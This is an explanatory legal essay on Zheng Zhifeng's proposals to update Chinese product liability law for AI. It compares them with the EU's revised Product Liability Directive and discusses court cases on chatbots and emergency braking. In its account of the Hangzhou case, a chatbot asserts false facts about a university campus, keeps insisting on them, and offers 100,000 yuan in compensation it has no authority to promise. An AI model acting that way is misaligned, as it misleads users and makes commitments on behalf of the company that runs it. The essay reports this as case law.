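# Zheng Zhifeng's proposals for updating Chinese product liability law for artificial intelligence

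## Chinese product liability law and the case for reform

Product liability is the duty of a producer or seller to compensate for harm that a defective product causes. China's rules on it are mainly in two statutes. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, contains the general rules on compensation. The Product Quality Law defines "product" and "defect" and lists the defences available to a producer. It dates from 1993, and China Justice Observer's *Product Quality Law of China (2018)* lists amendments in 2000, 2009 and 2018, all before AI products that keep changing after they are sold became common. In articles from 2024 and 2025, Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰), a law professor in Chongqing, has proposed how Chinese law should deal with harm these products cause.

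Zheng holds a chair at the science and technology law institute of Southwest University of Political Science and Law. Zheng was already interested in machines that injure people in 2019, when, as a lecturer who also ran a research centre on self-driving law, Zheng translated part of a book by the American lawyer John Frank Weaver for a Chinese law journal. In *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (2019) ("The Legal Liability of AI Robots"), Weaver argues that sometimes nobody is to blame because the human supervisor was careful, no one else caused the accident, and the product has no defect. For those cases, Weaver would make the AI a legal person and have it pay out of insurance or a reserve fund. The translation doesn't show that Zheng agreed with this argument, and Zheng's own 2024 proposals rely on the liability of producers.

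Zheng also helped write the "scholars' draft" of a Chinese AI law, which appeared in March 2024. In a symposium in Beihang University's social science journal, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), he describes it as the joint work of seven universities, including the China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang Linghan, a professor there, explains that the draft sets extra duties for "critical AI", such as systems in critical infrastructure or ones that strongly affect people's lives and freedom, and provides exemptions for scientific research and free open-source AI. Neither the draft nor a rival text from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the *Model AI Law 2.0*, has official status.

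### How a claim works today

If a robot lawnmower runs over a neighbour's foot and a defect in the mower caused the injury, the producer must pay under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, however careful it was and even if the neighbour did not buy the mower. Article 41 of the Product Quality Law contains the same rule, which is known as no-fault liability.

The neighbour may instead sue the shop under Article 1203 of the Code and Article 43 of the older law. The shop cannot defeat the claim by showing that it did nothing wrong. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) explains that the seller's fault matters later, when the businesses settle among themselves who bears the cost. A blameless seller recovers its money from the producer, and either of them can recover from, say, a haulier who damaged the goods in transit.

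The victim must prove that the product had a defect, that harm occurred, and that the defect caused the harm. Article 46 of the Product Quality Law defines "defect" in terms of safety standards and unreasonable danger, meaning a danger that a user need not accept. Even if the victim proves all of this, the producer has three defences, two of which depend on the state of the product, or of science, when the producer put the product into circulation (released it to the market). According to Chambers, defendants mostly contest defect and causation.

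| Rule | Civil Code | Product Quality Law |
|---|---|---|
| Producer liable without fault | Article 1202 | Article 41 |
| Choice of suing producer or seller | Article 1203 | Article 43 |
| Meaning of "product" | – | Article 2 |
| Meaning of "defect" | – | Article 46 |
| Producer's defences | – | Article 41 |
| Duty to warn or recall after release | Article 1206 | – |
| Punitive damages for knowing misconduct | Article 1207 | – |
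| Time limit for suing | Article 188 (three years) | Article 45 (two years) |

The last row shows a small difference between the two statutes, and a bigger one concerns damage to the defective product itself. Article 41 of the Product Quality Law covers injury and damage to *other* property, so a buyer whose mower burned down the shed could claim for the shed in tort but needed a separate contract claim for the mower. In September 2024 the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation of the Civil Code that lets the buyer claim for both in one tort suit, and Chambers treats that interpretation as overriding the older law. The Product Quality Law would therefore need minor revision even without AI.

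### Where AI strains the scheme

The mower is plainly a product, but it is less clear whether the software that steers it is one, particularly if that software runs on a remote server. A hospital may also buy a diagnostic program that comes with no hardware. Article 2 covers goods processed or manufactured for sale, which could be read to include or exclude software.

An AI product can also become defective after it is sold. Suppose a robotic mower could recognise a foot when it left the factory in March, but a software update in July made it worse at this. Or suppose it was never updated, but learned from months in an empty garden that soft obstacles are usually grass. The producer can truthfully say that the mower had no such defect when it went on sale. That would be a fair answer if the defect were a loose blade, since the owner's handling or a bad repair probably loosened it. It seems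 much less fair when the producer wrote the update or designed the mower to learn.

Proof is a third difficulty. A defect in a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set in training) cannot be photographed like a loose blade, and the producer holds most of the records. An earlier Chinese article on how tort law should deal with harm caused by AI, *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, concluded that victims would struggle to establish a design defect in AI and that the defendant should therefore have to disprove one. It also proposed making AI designers liable without fault, alongside producers.

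That last idea addresses a further problem, which is that several companies may contribute to one product. One may supply the training data, another may build the vision model, and a third may adapt the model for gardens before the mower company sells the product under its own brand. The statutes, however, refer to producers and sellers. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another contributor to Yang and colleagues, complains that current legislation tends to place responsibility on whoever provides the AI service, although that firm often has little control over the technology.

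Some of these strains are more serious than others. Victims can easily find the firm whose brand is on the mower, so the long supply chain is mostly a problem for the companies, unless that firm is insolvent or abroad. Opacity hurts victims directly, but judges can address it without new legislation, and Chinese courts already relax the burden of proof in many product cases. The case for legislation is strongest for the meaning of "product" and the fixed moment of circulation, because both are in the text of the statute. One court may read the words broadly and another may not, so neither companies nor victims can plan around the outcome.

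### Drafting the two laws together

Zheng's first proposal in *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) ("Updating the Legislation on AI Product Liability") is to start work on the AI Law alongside the revision of the Product Quality Law, so that the safety rules for AI products fit the liability rules.

One reason the timetable matters is that, under Article 46, breaching a safety standard can make a product defective, so safety standards for AI also partly determine liability. If the AI Law required producers to monitor their systems after release and correct dangerous behaviour, but the Product Quality Law still judged defects as of the day of release, the mower company could ignore a run of accident reports, breach its safety duty, and still argue in the neighbour's lawsuit that the mower was not defective in March. The neighbour might rely on Article 1206 of the Civil Code, which covers producers who fail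 to act on a defect they discover after release, but would then have to argue that what the mower learned in the garden counts as such a defect.

The two statutes would also cover different stages of a product's life. Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law argues in Yang and colleagues that the requirement that a product be put into circulation limits product liability but should not limit the AI Law, which should apply from development through use. If the legislature follows that advice, many duties will begin before release or continue after it, and someone will have to decide for each whether a breach helps an injured person's claim. It seems easier to decide that when both texts are considered together.

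Reforming the two laws together risks delay, because the faster one has to wait for the slower and people get hurt in the meantime. A legislature could instead pass one law now and add cross-references later, or leave the gaps to the Supreme People's Court, which closed one in 2024. This is a reasonable objection to making each law wait for the other, but it has less force against Zheng's actual request, that the two procedures start together. Drafters who share definitions and know each other's plans can avoid most of the mismatches even if their laws pass a year or two apart.

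Zheng argues that the AI Law should state what China has already learned about governing AI, respond to the industry's big open problems, including legal liability, and leave other gaps for later laws to fill. The essay in Yang and colleagues describes these gaps with the Chinese term for the paper that a painter leaves blank. Even the Civil Code, which drew on a much older body of law, had to leave many. The AI Law covers both public and private law, scholars still disagree about its basic concepts, and the legislature will probably prefer broad provisions to detailed ones.

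Some of the later laws would cover the components of AI, namely algorithms, computing power and data. Others would cover applications, which each raise different legal problems. Self-driving cars raise the question of who is liable for an accident, while face recognition mostly raises questions about lawful data use, and generative AI about copyright. Zheng suggests connecting the general law to these specific laws in two ways. The general law would have a chapter setting out the typical problems of special applications (the scholars' draft covers nine, including medical AI and self-driving cars). It would also have clauses that apply unless "the law provides otherwise", so that a later statute could depart from the general rules on rights, duties and liability.

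This is in some tension with the coordination proposal. If the AI Law includes little on liability, the drafters of the Product Quality Law have little to coordinate with, and each later law on a specific application must also be made consistent with the existing ones. One way to reconcile the two proposals is to put the shared definitions and general liability rules in these first two laws and leave only the exceptions for later.

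### Where the two laws stand

Neither law had been passed by late 2026. The AI Law has been on official lists since June 2023, when the State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft among the bills it was preparing to submit to the legislature. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative work plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. The plan puts the "healthy development" of AI among its preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies are to research and draft for review if circumstances allow.

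On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and on key applications. Zheng's essay divides up the legislation in almost the same way. But the idea was common among Chinese scholars (Cheng recommended something similar for self-driving cars and medicine), so the resemblance is weak evidence of Zheng's influence.

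The revision of the Product Quality Law started earlier but has shown little recent public progress. The State Administration for Market Regulation published a draft on 18 October 2023 and took comments for a month; an English text is available as SESEC's *Product Quality Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Comments)* (2023). The legislature had still not enacted it when Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) came out. The law is not on any of the three lists in the NPC Standing Committee's plan for 2026, although the plan allows for unlisted bills. In November 2026 the Standing Committee's leaders also forwarded a package amending 15 laws, of which Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) names only the Emergency Response Law. Such a package could include a narrow amendment to the Product Quality Law, but a rewrite of the liability rules would be unusual there.

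Meanwhile, a law on one application has moved ahead of both. On 25 August 2026 the legislature took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with new rules for self-driving cars. According to Zhang and Peng's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026), such a car would have to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules and be registered before it could use the road, and its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations. Zheng's essay proposes passing the general law first and leaving gaps in it for laws like this one to fill, but China may well pass the specific law first. The provisions Zhang and Peng describe concern violations, so an injured pedestrian would still rely on the general law for compensation.

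On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed reforming two sets of liability rules. A revised Product Liability Directive would replace the EU's 1985 rules on defective products and expressly cover software, and an AI Liability Directive would make it easier to prove fault-based claims over AI. The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

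## Which AI systems are products, and when they are defective

Someone injured by an AI system can win a no-fault product liability claim only if the system is a product and was defective. Zheng discusses both requirements in the first half of the 2024 article on product liability.

### Physical form

The Chinese text of Article 2 of the Product Quality Law circularly defines a product as a product processed or made for sale. Neither this wording nor an English translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Product Quality*, mentions physical form, and Zheng concludes that physical form does not determine whether an AI system is a product. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) considers medical AI "highly likely" to be a product for much the same reason, since Chinese law defines products mainly by whether they are for sale. A hospital that used such a system would generally not be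 liable under the product liability rules unless it caused the defect.

The argument for Zheng's view is that if a bug stops a mower's steering program from avoiding feet, the injury is the same whether the program came on a chip or over the internet, and the producer could have prevented it equally well. A rule that depended on the chip would also encourage companies to sell hardware and software separately.

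The 2023 draft revision of the Product Quality Law could make this view harder to defend. Its Article 2 replaces the second "product" in the definition with *wupin* (物品), an ordinary word for a physical article. A court that wished to exclude software could point to this change, although the drafters may only have wanted to remove the circularity. The EU avoided the problem by listing software as a product in Article 4 of the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, alongside electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer. Recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, adds that software is a product whether customers store it on a device or reach it through the cloud.

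### Products and services

Zheng would decide type by type whether an AI system is a product or a service. The distinction matters because a victim who sues over a service normally has to prove fault. However, *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024), another of Zheng's articles, proposes a form of liability that would cover both products and services. The three examples below are illustrations, not Zheng's own.

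A driverless car is easy to classify as a product because a factory makes thousands of them, inspectors can test them before sale, and the software is part of the car. Han Xuzhi, in Yang and colleagues, calls driverless cars and surgical robots typical AI products. If a taxi company operates the car, its passengers are buying a service, but the car is still the manufacturer's product, and an injured passenger can sue on that basis.

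If physical form is irrelevant, a downloaded program that marks suspected tumours on hospital scans looks like a product. Every hospital gets the same program, it has one purpose, and the developer can measure its error rate before selling it. Running the program on the developer's server shouldn't change whether it is a product, since the same scans would produce the same marks. It would be different if a radiologist employed by the developer reviewed each scan, because the hospital would then be paying partly for professional judgment.

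A hosted chatbot is the hardest to classify. It resembles a service because it has no fixed purpose and composes each answer on request. But it also resembles a product, because millions of people use the same model and nobody at the company considers an individual user's question as a lawyer or doctor would. Many chatbots are also free, so they may not meet a definition that requires manufacture "for sale". That need not exclude them, since the 2023 draft would make businesses responsible for defective gifts and prizes, and the EU directive covers free products that a company supplies in the course of business.

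Under the EU directive, all three examples are products. The directive doesn't cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls the service. Examples in Recital 17 are live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. Internet access doesn't count as a component, although a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may itself be defective.

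The EU rule is easier to apply than Zheng's. Under it, a developer knows before release that its software is a product, whereas sorting by type leaves some developers and victims waiting for a court to decide. Zheng's approach is more flexible because a court could apply no-fault liability to the tumour program without also applying it to every general-purpose chatbot.

### Information as a product

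Zheng's most ambitious claim about products is that the information an AI system outputs may itself become one. The EU directive excludes information. Under Recital 13, product liability should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books, or to mere source code. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 2021, in a case about a newspaper health column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

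Zheng therefore appears to go further than the EU, but the practical difference may be small. If a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, a European user cannot argue that the recommendation is a defective product, but can argue that the chatbot is defective because it makes such recommendations. A court might reject that argument because the harm came from information, which is excluded. This would be strange, since recital 13 expressly names AI systems as software that can be a product, and the exclusion would then cover most of the ways they hurt people. The tumour program, for example, also does its harm by giving wrong information.

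Zheng's claim would matter more when the output is sold separately from the system. Suppose a publisher sells a guide to edible mushrooms that a chatbot wrote, and a reader eats a poisonous one. The guide is just information under the EU directive, but on Zheng's view it might be a product, which would make the publisher liable without fault. It is hard to see why the law should treat the same mistake by a human author differently. The claim could be limited to outputs that a machine carries out directly, such as a dose that an infusion pump delivers. The EU similarly treats digital manufacturing files as products because they control machinery.

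### The Hangzhou chatbot case

The Hangzhou Internet Court has since ruled on a version of this question. Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a court reporters' account, describes the dispute as China's first tort case over an AI "hallucination", meaning false information that a model presents as fact.

The plaintiff, Liang, registered for a general-purpose chatbot app in March 2025. On 29 June Liang asked it about applying to a university, and it gave inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot still said that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website. The chatbot then said it had been wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the company that ran the app there, claiming 9,999 yuan.

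The court held that the chatbot's promise bound no one. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer or indicated that it would stand by its statements, and social custom did not yet give users good reason to rely on such a promise.

Liang also claimed in tort, for a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking the information. The court classified the chatbot as a service under China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI and gave four reasons for not applying product liability:

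- The service has no specific purpose, and there is no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
- The information it generates is not normally highly dangerous.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates.
- No-fault liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

Liang therefore had to show fault. The court found none, because the company had displayed prominent warnings about errors and used common techniques to improve accuracy. These included retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Liang also had no evidence of actual loss, and the court was not persuaded that the false information had affected the decision about where to apply. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

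The first of the four reasons is the strongest, but it would not apply to the tumour program, which has a specific purpose and a measurable error rate. The second is an odd argument against product liability, which also covers low-risk products such as kettles; the Civil Code has separate rules for highly dangerous activities. The third has some force, although a company that cannot predict a particular answer can still measure how often its model is wrong. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the court, defended the fourth in a comment published with Song and Wu's account, warning that strict liability at an early stage could discourage innovation. That is a reasonable policy concern, but a legislature could weigh it differently.

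The "service" label is also weaker evidence than it looks. Han pointed out in 2024 that the interim rules refer to services because the internet regulator that led work on them had a limited remit. The rules were not written to settle whether AI can be a product in tort law.

The ruling counts against treating a general chatbot's answers as products. But Zheng says only that outputs *may* be products, so a narrower version of the claim is still tenable, and the case was a poor test of it. Liang proved neither loss nor causation, and so would probably have lost under product liability too. The alleged loss was also purely economic, which does not trigger liability under the EU directive either. The court would face a much harder question if a user were poisoned after following a chatbot's advice.

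The law firm Gowling WLG's summary, "Courts classify GenAI as a service, not a product", is a broad conclusion to draw from one trial court's decision in a country without binding precedent. The Hangzhou court published the case as a "typical case" on 29 December 2025, which should increase its influence. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, still expect Chinese policy to explore whether product liability applies to AI. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who praised the judgment, acknowledged that scholars disagree sharply about the right basis for liability.

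### The two tests in Article 46

Once a court accepts that a system is a product, Article 46 of the Product Quality Law provides two tests of defect. Under the general test, a product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or to other property. If a national or industry standard protects health and safety, a product that fails to meet it is defective.

Chambers reports that even when a product meets the standard, courts ask whether it was as safe as a reasonable person would expect. Meeting the standard is therefore necessary but not sufficient to avoid a finding of defect, although the article, read literally, might protect any product that meets it.

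Zheng argues that technical standards should pay particular attention to the new safety needs of AI products. A traditional standard for lawnmowers might specify a blade guard and a maximum stopping time. One for robotic mowers could also require them to resist hacking, recognise a foot in poor light, and pass the tests again after each major update. In *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* (2020), on producers' criminal liability, Huang Chenchen found that China had no system of safety standards for AI products. China has made some progress since then. Chambers lists a 2025 standard on the safety of educational robots, but it is recommended rather than mandatory.

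The 2023 draft would reduce the role of standards in these lawsuits, because Article 108 defines a defect as an unreasonable danger and drops the second test. Producers would still have to meet mandatory standards and could be fined for breaching them, but a victim could no longer prove a defect simply by proving a breach. Courts would probably still treat the breach as strong evidence, but better AI standards would help victims less than under the current law. Zheng's proposal on standards therefore works best if the legislature keeps the second test.

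### Zheng's danger test and Article 7

Standards will never cover everything an AI product might do, so the meaning of "unreasonable danger" matters a great deal. Zheng proposes that courts consider product descriptions, the effect of other products, self-learning, and updates, among other subjective and objective factors. For the mower, a court might ask whether it was advertised as safe around children, whether a faulty garden sensor gave it wrong data, what it had learned from the garden, and what the July update changed.

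Article 7 of the EU directive starts from the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. It then lists circumstances for courts to consider, and all four of Zheng's factors have some counterpart there.

| Factor | Zheng | Article 7 of the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Product description | Named | Presentation, labelling, design and instructions |
| Other products | Named | Foreseeable effect of products likely to be used together with it |
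| Self-learning | Named | Effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features |
| Updates | Named | Safety judged when the product leaves the manufacturer's control |
| Safety rules | Separate test, through technical standards | Relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity |
| Foreseeable use | Not named | Included |
| Recalls and official interventions | Not named | Included |
| Needs of the intended users | Not named | Included |
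| Failure of a product meant to prevent harm | Not named | Included |

Zheng's list is open-ended, so a Chinese court could also consider the unnamed factors. The more important differences are in the factors that both lists contain. Article 7 covers only the *foreseeable* effect of other products. Without such a limit, the mower's producer might be liable for the effect of any cheap device that an owner connects to it.

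Self-learning could help either side. The victim can argue that the mower learned something dangerous, and the producer can reply that it learned this from the owner's garden. Under the recitals of the EU directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This seems right, because the manufacturer decides what the mower can learn and the owner usually doesn't know that it is learning. A Chinese statute that merely listed self-learning as a factor would not settle which side it helps.

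Updates make it less clear when a product should be judged for defects. Under Article 7, if the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, the product is judged as of the moment that control ends. Under Recital 19, a manufacturer who can still supply updates remains in control, so the mower's July update would count in deciding whether it was defective. In China the same issue mostly arises through the producer's defence that the defect appeared after sale. Article 7 also provides that a product is not defective merely because a better version or update exists.

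### The emergency braking cases

Chinese courts have already applied the danger test to car software in two cases, with opposite results. Both concerned automatic emergency braking, which is meant to stop a car when it detects an obstacle.

In the first, a consumer bought an electric car after reading the merchant's claims about its braking system and later found that the system had substantial limitations. The manual said that the system only assisted the driver and could not replace one. Dai and colleagues report that a district court in Huaihua, Hunan, nonetheless found the car defective because the system did not provide the safety that a consumer could reasonably expect and so posed an unreasonable danger.

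In the second case, the system could not detect certain targets in particular situations, a limitation clearly disclosed to buyers in the manual. The intermediate court in Taizhou, Jiangsu, held that such a limitation was not an unreasonable danger and found no defect. Both judgments are now in the People's Court Case Database as "cases for reference", so other judges may draw on either.

Dai and colleagues conclude that, without an applicable standard, courts may use the marketing, the manual, the disclaimers and the state of technology to work out what consumers can expect. The two results are compatible if a specific warning counts for more than a general one. Drivers can learn when to be careful from a warning such as "this system may not detect certain targets". A general statement such as "this system only assists the driver" could accompany almost any car and does little to correct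 an advertisement that promised more. On this reading, Chinese courts already consider product descriptions, the first of Zheng's factors. Neither case was decided on self-learning or updates, so those parts of the test would be newer.

The Taizhou approach of relying on warnings makes some sense when the buyer complains, since the buyer could have driven differently or chosen another car. It makes much less sense for an injured pedestrian, who has never read the manual but can also sue under Chinese product liability law. The EU directive is stricter. Its recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, as when an emergency braking system doesn't brake. If China adopts Zheng's test, it would be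 worth adding that a product description can limit only the buyer's expectations, not a bystander's.

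## Proving causation and limiting the producer's defences

A patient who shows that a tumour-spotting program is a defective product must also show that the defect caused the harm, and the producer may still have a defence. Zheng discusses causation and defences in the second half of the 2024 article.

### Assistive and substitutive AI

Zheng proposes that courts distinguish assistive AI, which supports a human decision, from substitutive AI, which replaces the human. Courts should then judge whether the user's act, or the AI's own autonomous act, displaces the defect as the legal cause of the harm. For example, if a faulty lock lets a stranger start a robotic mower and deliberately drive it at someone, the lock contributes to the injury, but many courts would treat the crime as the legal cause and not hold the producer liable.

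Other writers had made similar distinctions. In the text that Zheng translated in 2019, Weaver held that people must supervise AI that improves their own work, but not AI that exists for their convenience. The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in *The Price of Autonomy*, separates "complementary" from "substitutive" medical AI. He observes that courts have tended to shift liability from the makers of medical devices to the professionals who use them, and objects that tools can be defective too. He would hold vendors of defective complementary AI liable for negligence, but the patient would have to prove it. Zheng's approach is more generous to the patient because it works within no-fault product liability and adds a presumption of causation.

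### A missed tumour

Take a program that reads lung scans. Its developer trained it almost entirely on images from new scanners, so it often misses small tumours on images from old ones. It reports a patient's scan as clear. A year later another hospital finds the tumour, and by then the cancer has spread.

Suppose first that a radiologist reviewed the program's reading and signed the report. This is normal in China, where, according to Chambers, medical AI typically counts as an assistive tool and licensed clinicians remain liable. Zhang Xiaomei (2026), in *诊断辅助人工智能应用情境下医疗损害责任认定*, argues that a diagnostic program's output does not by itself set the standard of care. Doctors have a duty of "prudent re-judgment", which means using the program cautiously and checking its results.

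The developer will argue that the radiologist's decision, rather than the defect, caused the harm. That is right if the radiologist never opened the program's output, because the defect then played no part. The argument is much less convincing if the radiologist glanced at the scan, saw the word "clear" and moved on. People predictably trust a machine that is usually right, and the developer sells the program partly as a way to save radiologists' attention. If that trust released the developer from liability, it would do so in exactly the cases where the program influenced the diagnosis. The radiologist may also be at fault, but the program can still have contributed to the harm.

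The European Union's revised directive is firmer on this point. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Once the patient has shown that the defect was a cause, the radiologist's mistake affects only how the developer and the hospital divide the compensation between themselves.

If a program sends its result straight to the patient, with no doctor involved, the developer can only argue that the program reached its reading in a way that nobody designed. Such direct use is still unusual. In *人工智能医疗监管与治理创新*, Chen Bingshu and Wang Yue (2024) report that most regulators expect a doctor to confirm the reading and take legal responsibility for it, although the World Health Organization has suggested independent use of AI in diagnosing tuberculosis.

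The argument that an AI's autonomous act, rather than a defect, caused the harm should normally fail. An AI is not a legal person, as the Hangzhou court held in the chatbot case, so its "act" is just the product operating. If autonomy could displace a defect as the cause, producers of the most autonomous products would bear the least liability. The argument is stronger when the autonomous act comes from another company's system, such as an image-sharpening tool that erased the tumour before the program analysed the scan.

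Liu Ruishuang (2025), in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨*, makes a similar distinction in medical malpractice law. Liu argues that existing rules still work when the AI has too little autonomy to affect who is treating the patient or what caused the harm, but no longer fit once high autonomy fundamentally changes the causal relationship.

The distinction between assistive and substitutive systems is hard to apply because many systems described as assistive are substitutive in practice. A radiologist with twenty seconds for each scan is hardly making an independent decision, and a vendor could require a signature mainly to shift blame to the person who signs. Courts would do better to consider how much time and information the reviewer had than to rely on the program's description in the manual.

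### The presumption of causation

Zheng also proposes a presumption of causation, under which the court would treat the causal link as proved unless the defendant disproves it. Article 1230 of the Civil Code already sets a comparable rule for pollution, requiring the polluter to prove that its conduct did not cause the damage. The reasons for that rule apply fairly well to AI, since a developer can inspect the program's logs and rerun the scan, and the patient can't.

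In the version without a doctor, the patient would prove the defect and the harm. The developer would then have to show, for example, that the cancer had already spread by the day of the scan, or that a properly trained program would also have missed the tumour. In the version with a doctor, the developer could also show that the radiologist never saw the output. The presumption would therefore settle causation in cases where nobody can tell how far the radiologist relied on the program, which are probably common.

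But a presumption of causation doesn't establish the defect, which may be harder to prove. One missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect, because every program and every radiologist misses some. The patient needs the program's error rates for each scanner, which the developer holds. Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2020) went further than Zheng by proposing that the defendant should have to disprove a design defect. A less drastic remedy is to give the patient access to the developer's evidence.

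### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU combines the two remedies. Under Article 9 of the revised directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a neural network. Defendants can obtain evidence from claimants too.

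Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect |
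| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The patient could start with the program's report that the scan was clear and the scan itself, on which a specialist can now see the tumour. If the developer refused to hand over its test results, the court would presume a defect. If the results showed that the program often failed on old scanners, the patient could use them to prove a defect, and the court would presume causation because a missed tumour is typical of that defect. If the results were inconclusive, the patient could turn to the last row of the table. Under Recital 48 of the European Union's directive, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make causation hard to prove, but they must still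 show that the defect or causal link is likely.

Zheng's presumption resembles the fourth row. If China's legislature adopted it without a disclosure rule, it would mainly help patients who already had good evidence of a defect.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have covered claims that depend on fault, such as a claim against the hospital for misusing the program. Article 3, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have let a court order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before the victim sued, if the victim had asked for the evidence and been refused. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

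Article 4 contained a narrow presumption of causation. It linked the defendant's fault to the AI's output, but the claimant still had to prove that the output led to the damage. Suppose the hospital ignored the instructions and used the program, built for adults, on a child's scans. If this was reasonably likely to have influenced the reading, the court would presume that it did. The child's family would still have to prove that the wrong reading delayed treatment and that the delay did harm.

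For a high-risk system, the defendant could also defeat the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal also treated assistive AI differently from Zheng. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone notes that recital 15 left out damage "caused by a human assessment" where the AI had only supplied information or a recommendation. The directive might therefore not have covered the scan that a radiologist reviewed. Frattone objects that people often rely heavily on such recommendations, and suggests that courts could have read the exclusion narrowly. Zheng avoids this problem by keeping assistive AI within product liability and having the court examine what the human review contributed.

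The proposal was withdrawn in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. This did little to weaken the patient's claim against the developer, because Articles 9 and 10 of the revised Product Liability Directive remain. But the patient lost the proposed common European rules on disclosure and causation for a claim against the hospital, and must rely on national law. People whose harm falls outside product liability, such as job applicants rejected by a biased hiring program, must also rely on national law. These applicants can still cite a breach of the EU's AI Act as evidence of fault, but according to Verfassungsblog, the act gives individuals few rights they can enforce themselves.

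### Updates, self-learning and the later-defect defence

Even after a victim proves defect, harm and causation, Article 41 of the Product Quality Law gives the producer three defences. It can prove that:

- it had not put the product into circulation;
- the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation (the later-defect defence);
- the science and technology of that time could not reveal the defect (the development risk defence).

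The first covers cases such as a prototype that someone steals from the laboratory, and AI changes little about it.

Zheng argues that courts applying the later-defect defence should take account of updates and self-learning. The mower's July update is the clearest case, since the producer wrote the faulty code. A court could treat each update as a new release, or the legislature could deny the defence for defects the producer itself introduces.

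Self-learning may need less new law. If the mower learned that soft obstacles are usually grass, the victim can argue that its ability to learn something so dangerous was a defect already present when it left the factory, in which case the later-defect defence would fail. That argument doesn't work for the July update, because the faulty code did not exist in March. It also shouldn't cover everything the mower learns. If an owner deliberately trains it to ignore feet, the owner's own complaint is weaker, though an injured neighbour's is not.

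Article 11 of the EU directive keeps the later-defect defence but withdraws it for several causes within the manufacturer's control, including software, updates, connected digital services and substantial modifications. Recital 50 adds machine-learning algorithms. Consenting to another company's software can be enough to put it within the manufacturer's control. For example, if a manufacturer presents a television as including a video app, the manufacturer remains liable for a defect in the app even if the buyer downloads it from someone else's website.

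The manufacturer also loses the defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety. Recital 51 states that the directive creates no duty to supply updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied one and didn't may be liable for the consequences. It is not liable on this ground if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. Zheng's formula refers to updates that a producer makes. A Chinese statute would need to cover missing updates too, or a producer could improve its legal position by no longer updating its products.

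### The development risk defence

*The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) describes the development risks defence as one of the pillars of product liability law. The defence is unusually attractive to AI companies because a developer can almost always say that nobody could have predicted a particular error by a neural network. But researchers have long known that such networks fail on images unlike those in their training data, and a developer can test for this. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the court describes the defect as "missed this tumour" or as "unreliable on old scanners". The second description is better because it refers to something a producer could look for.

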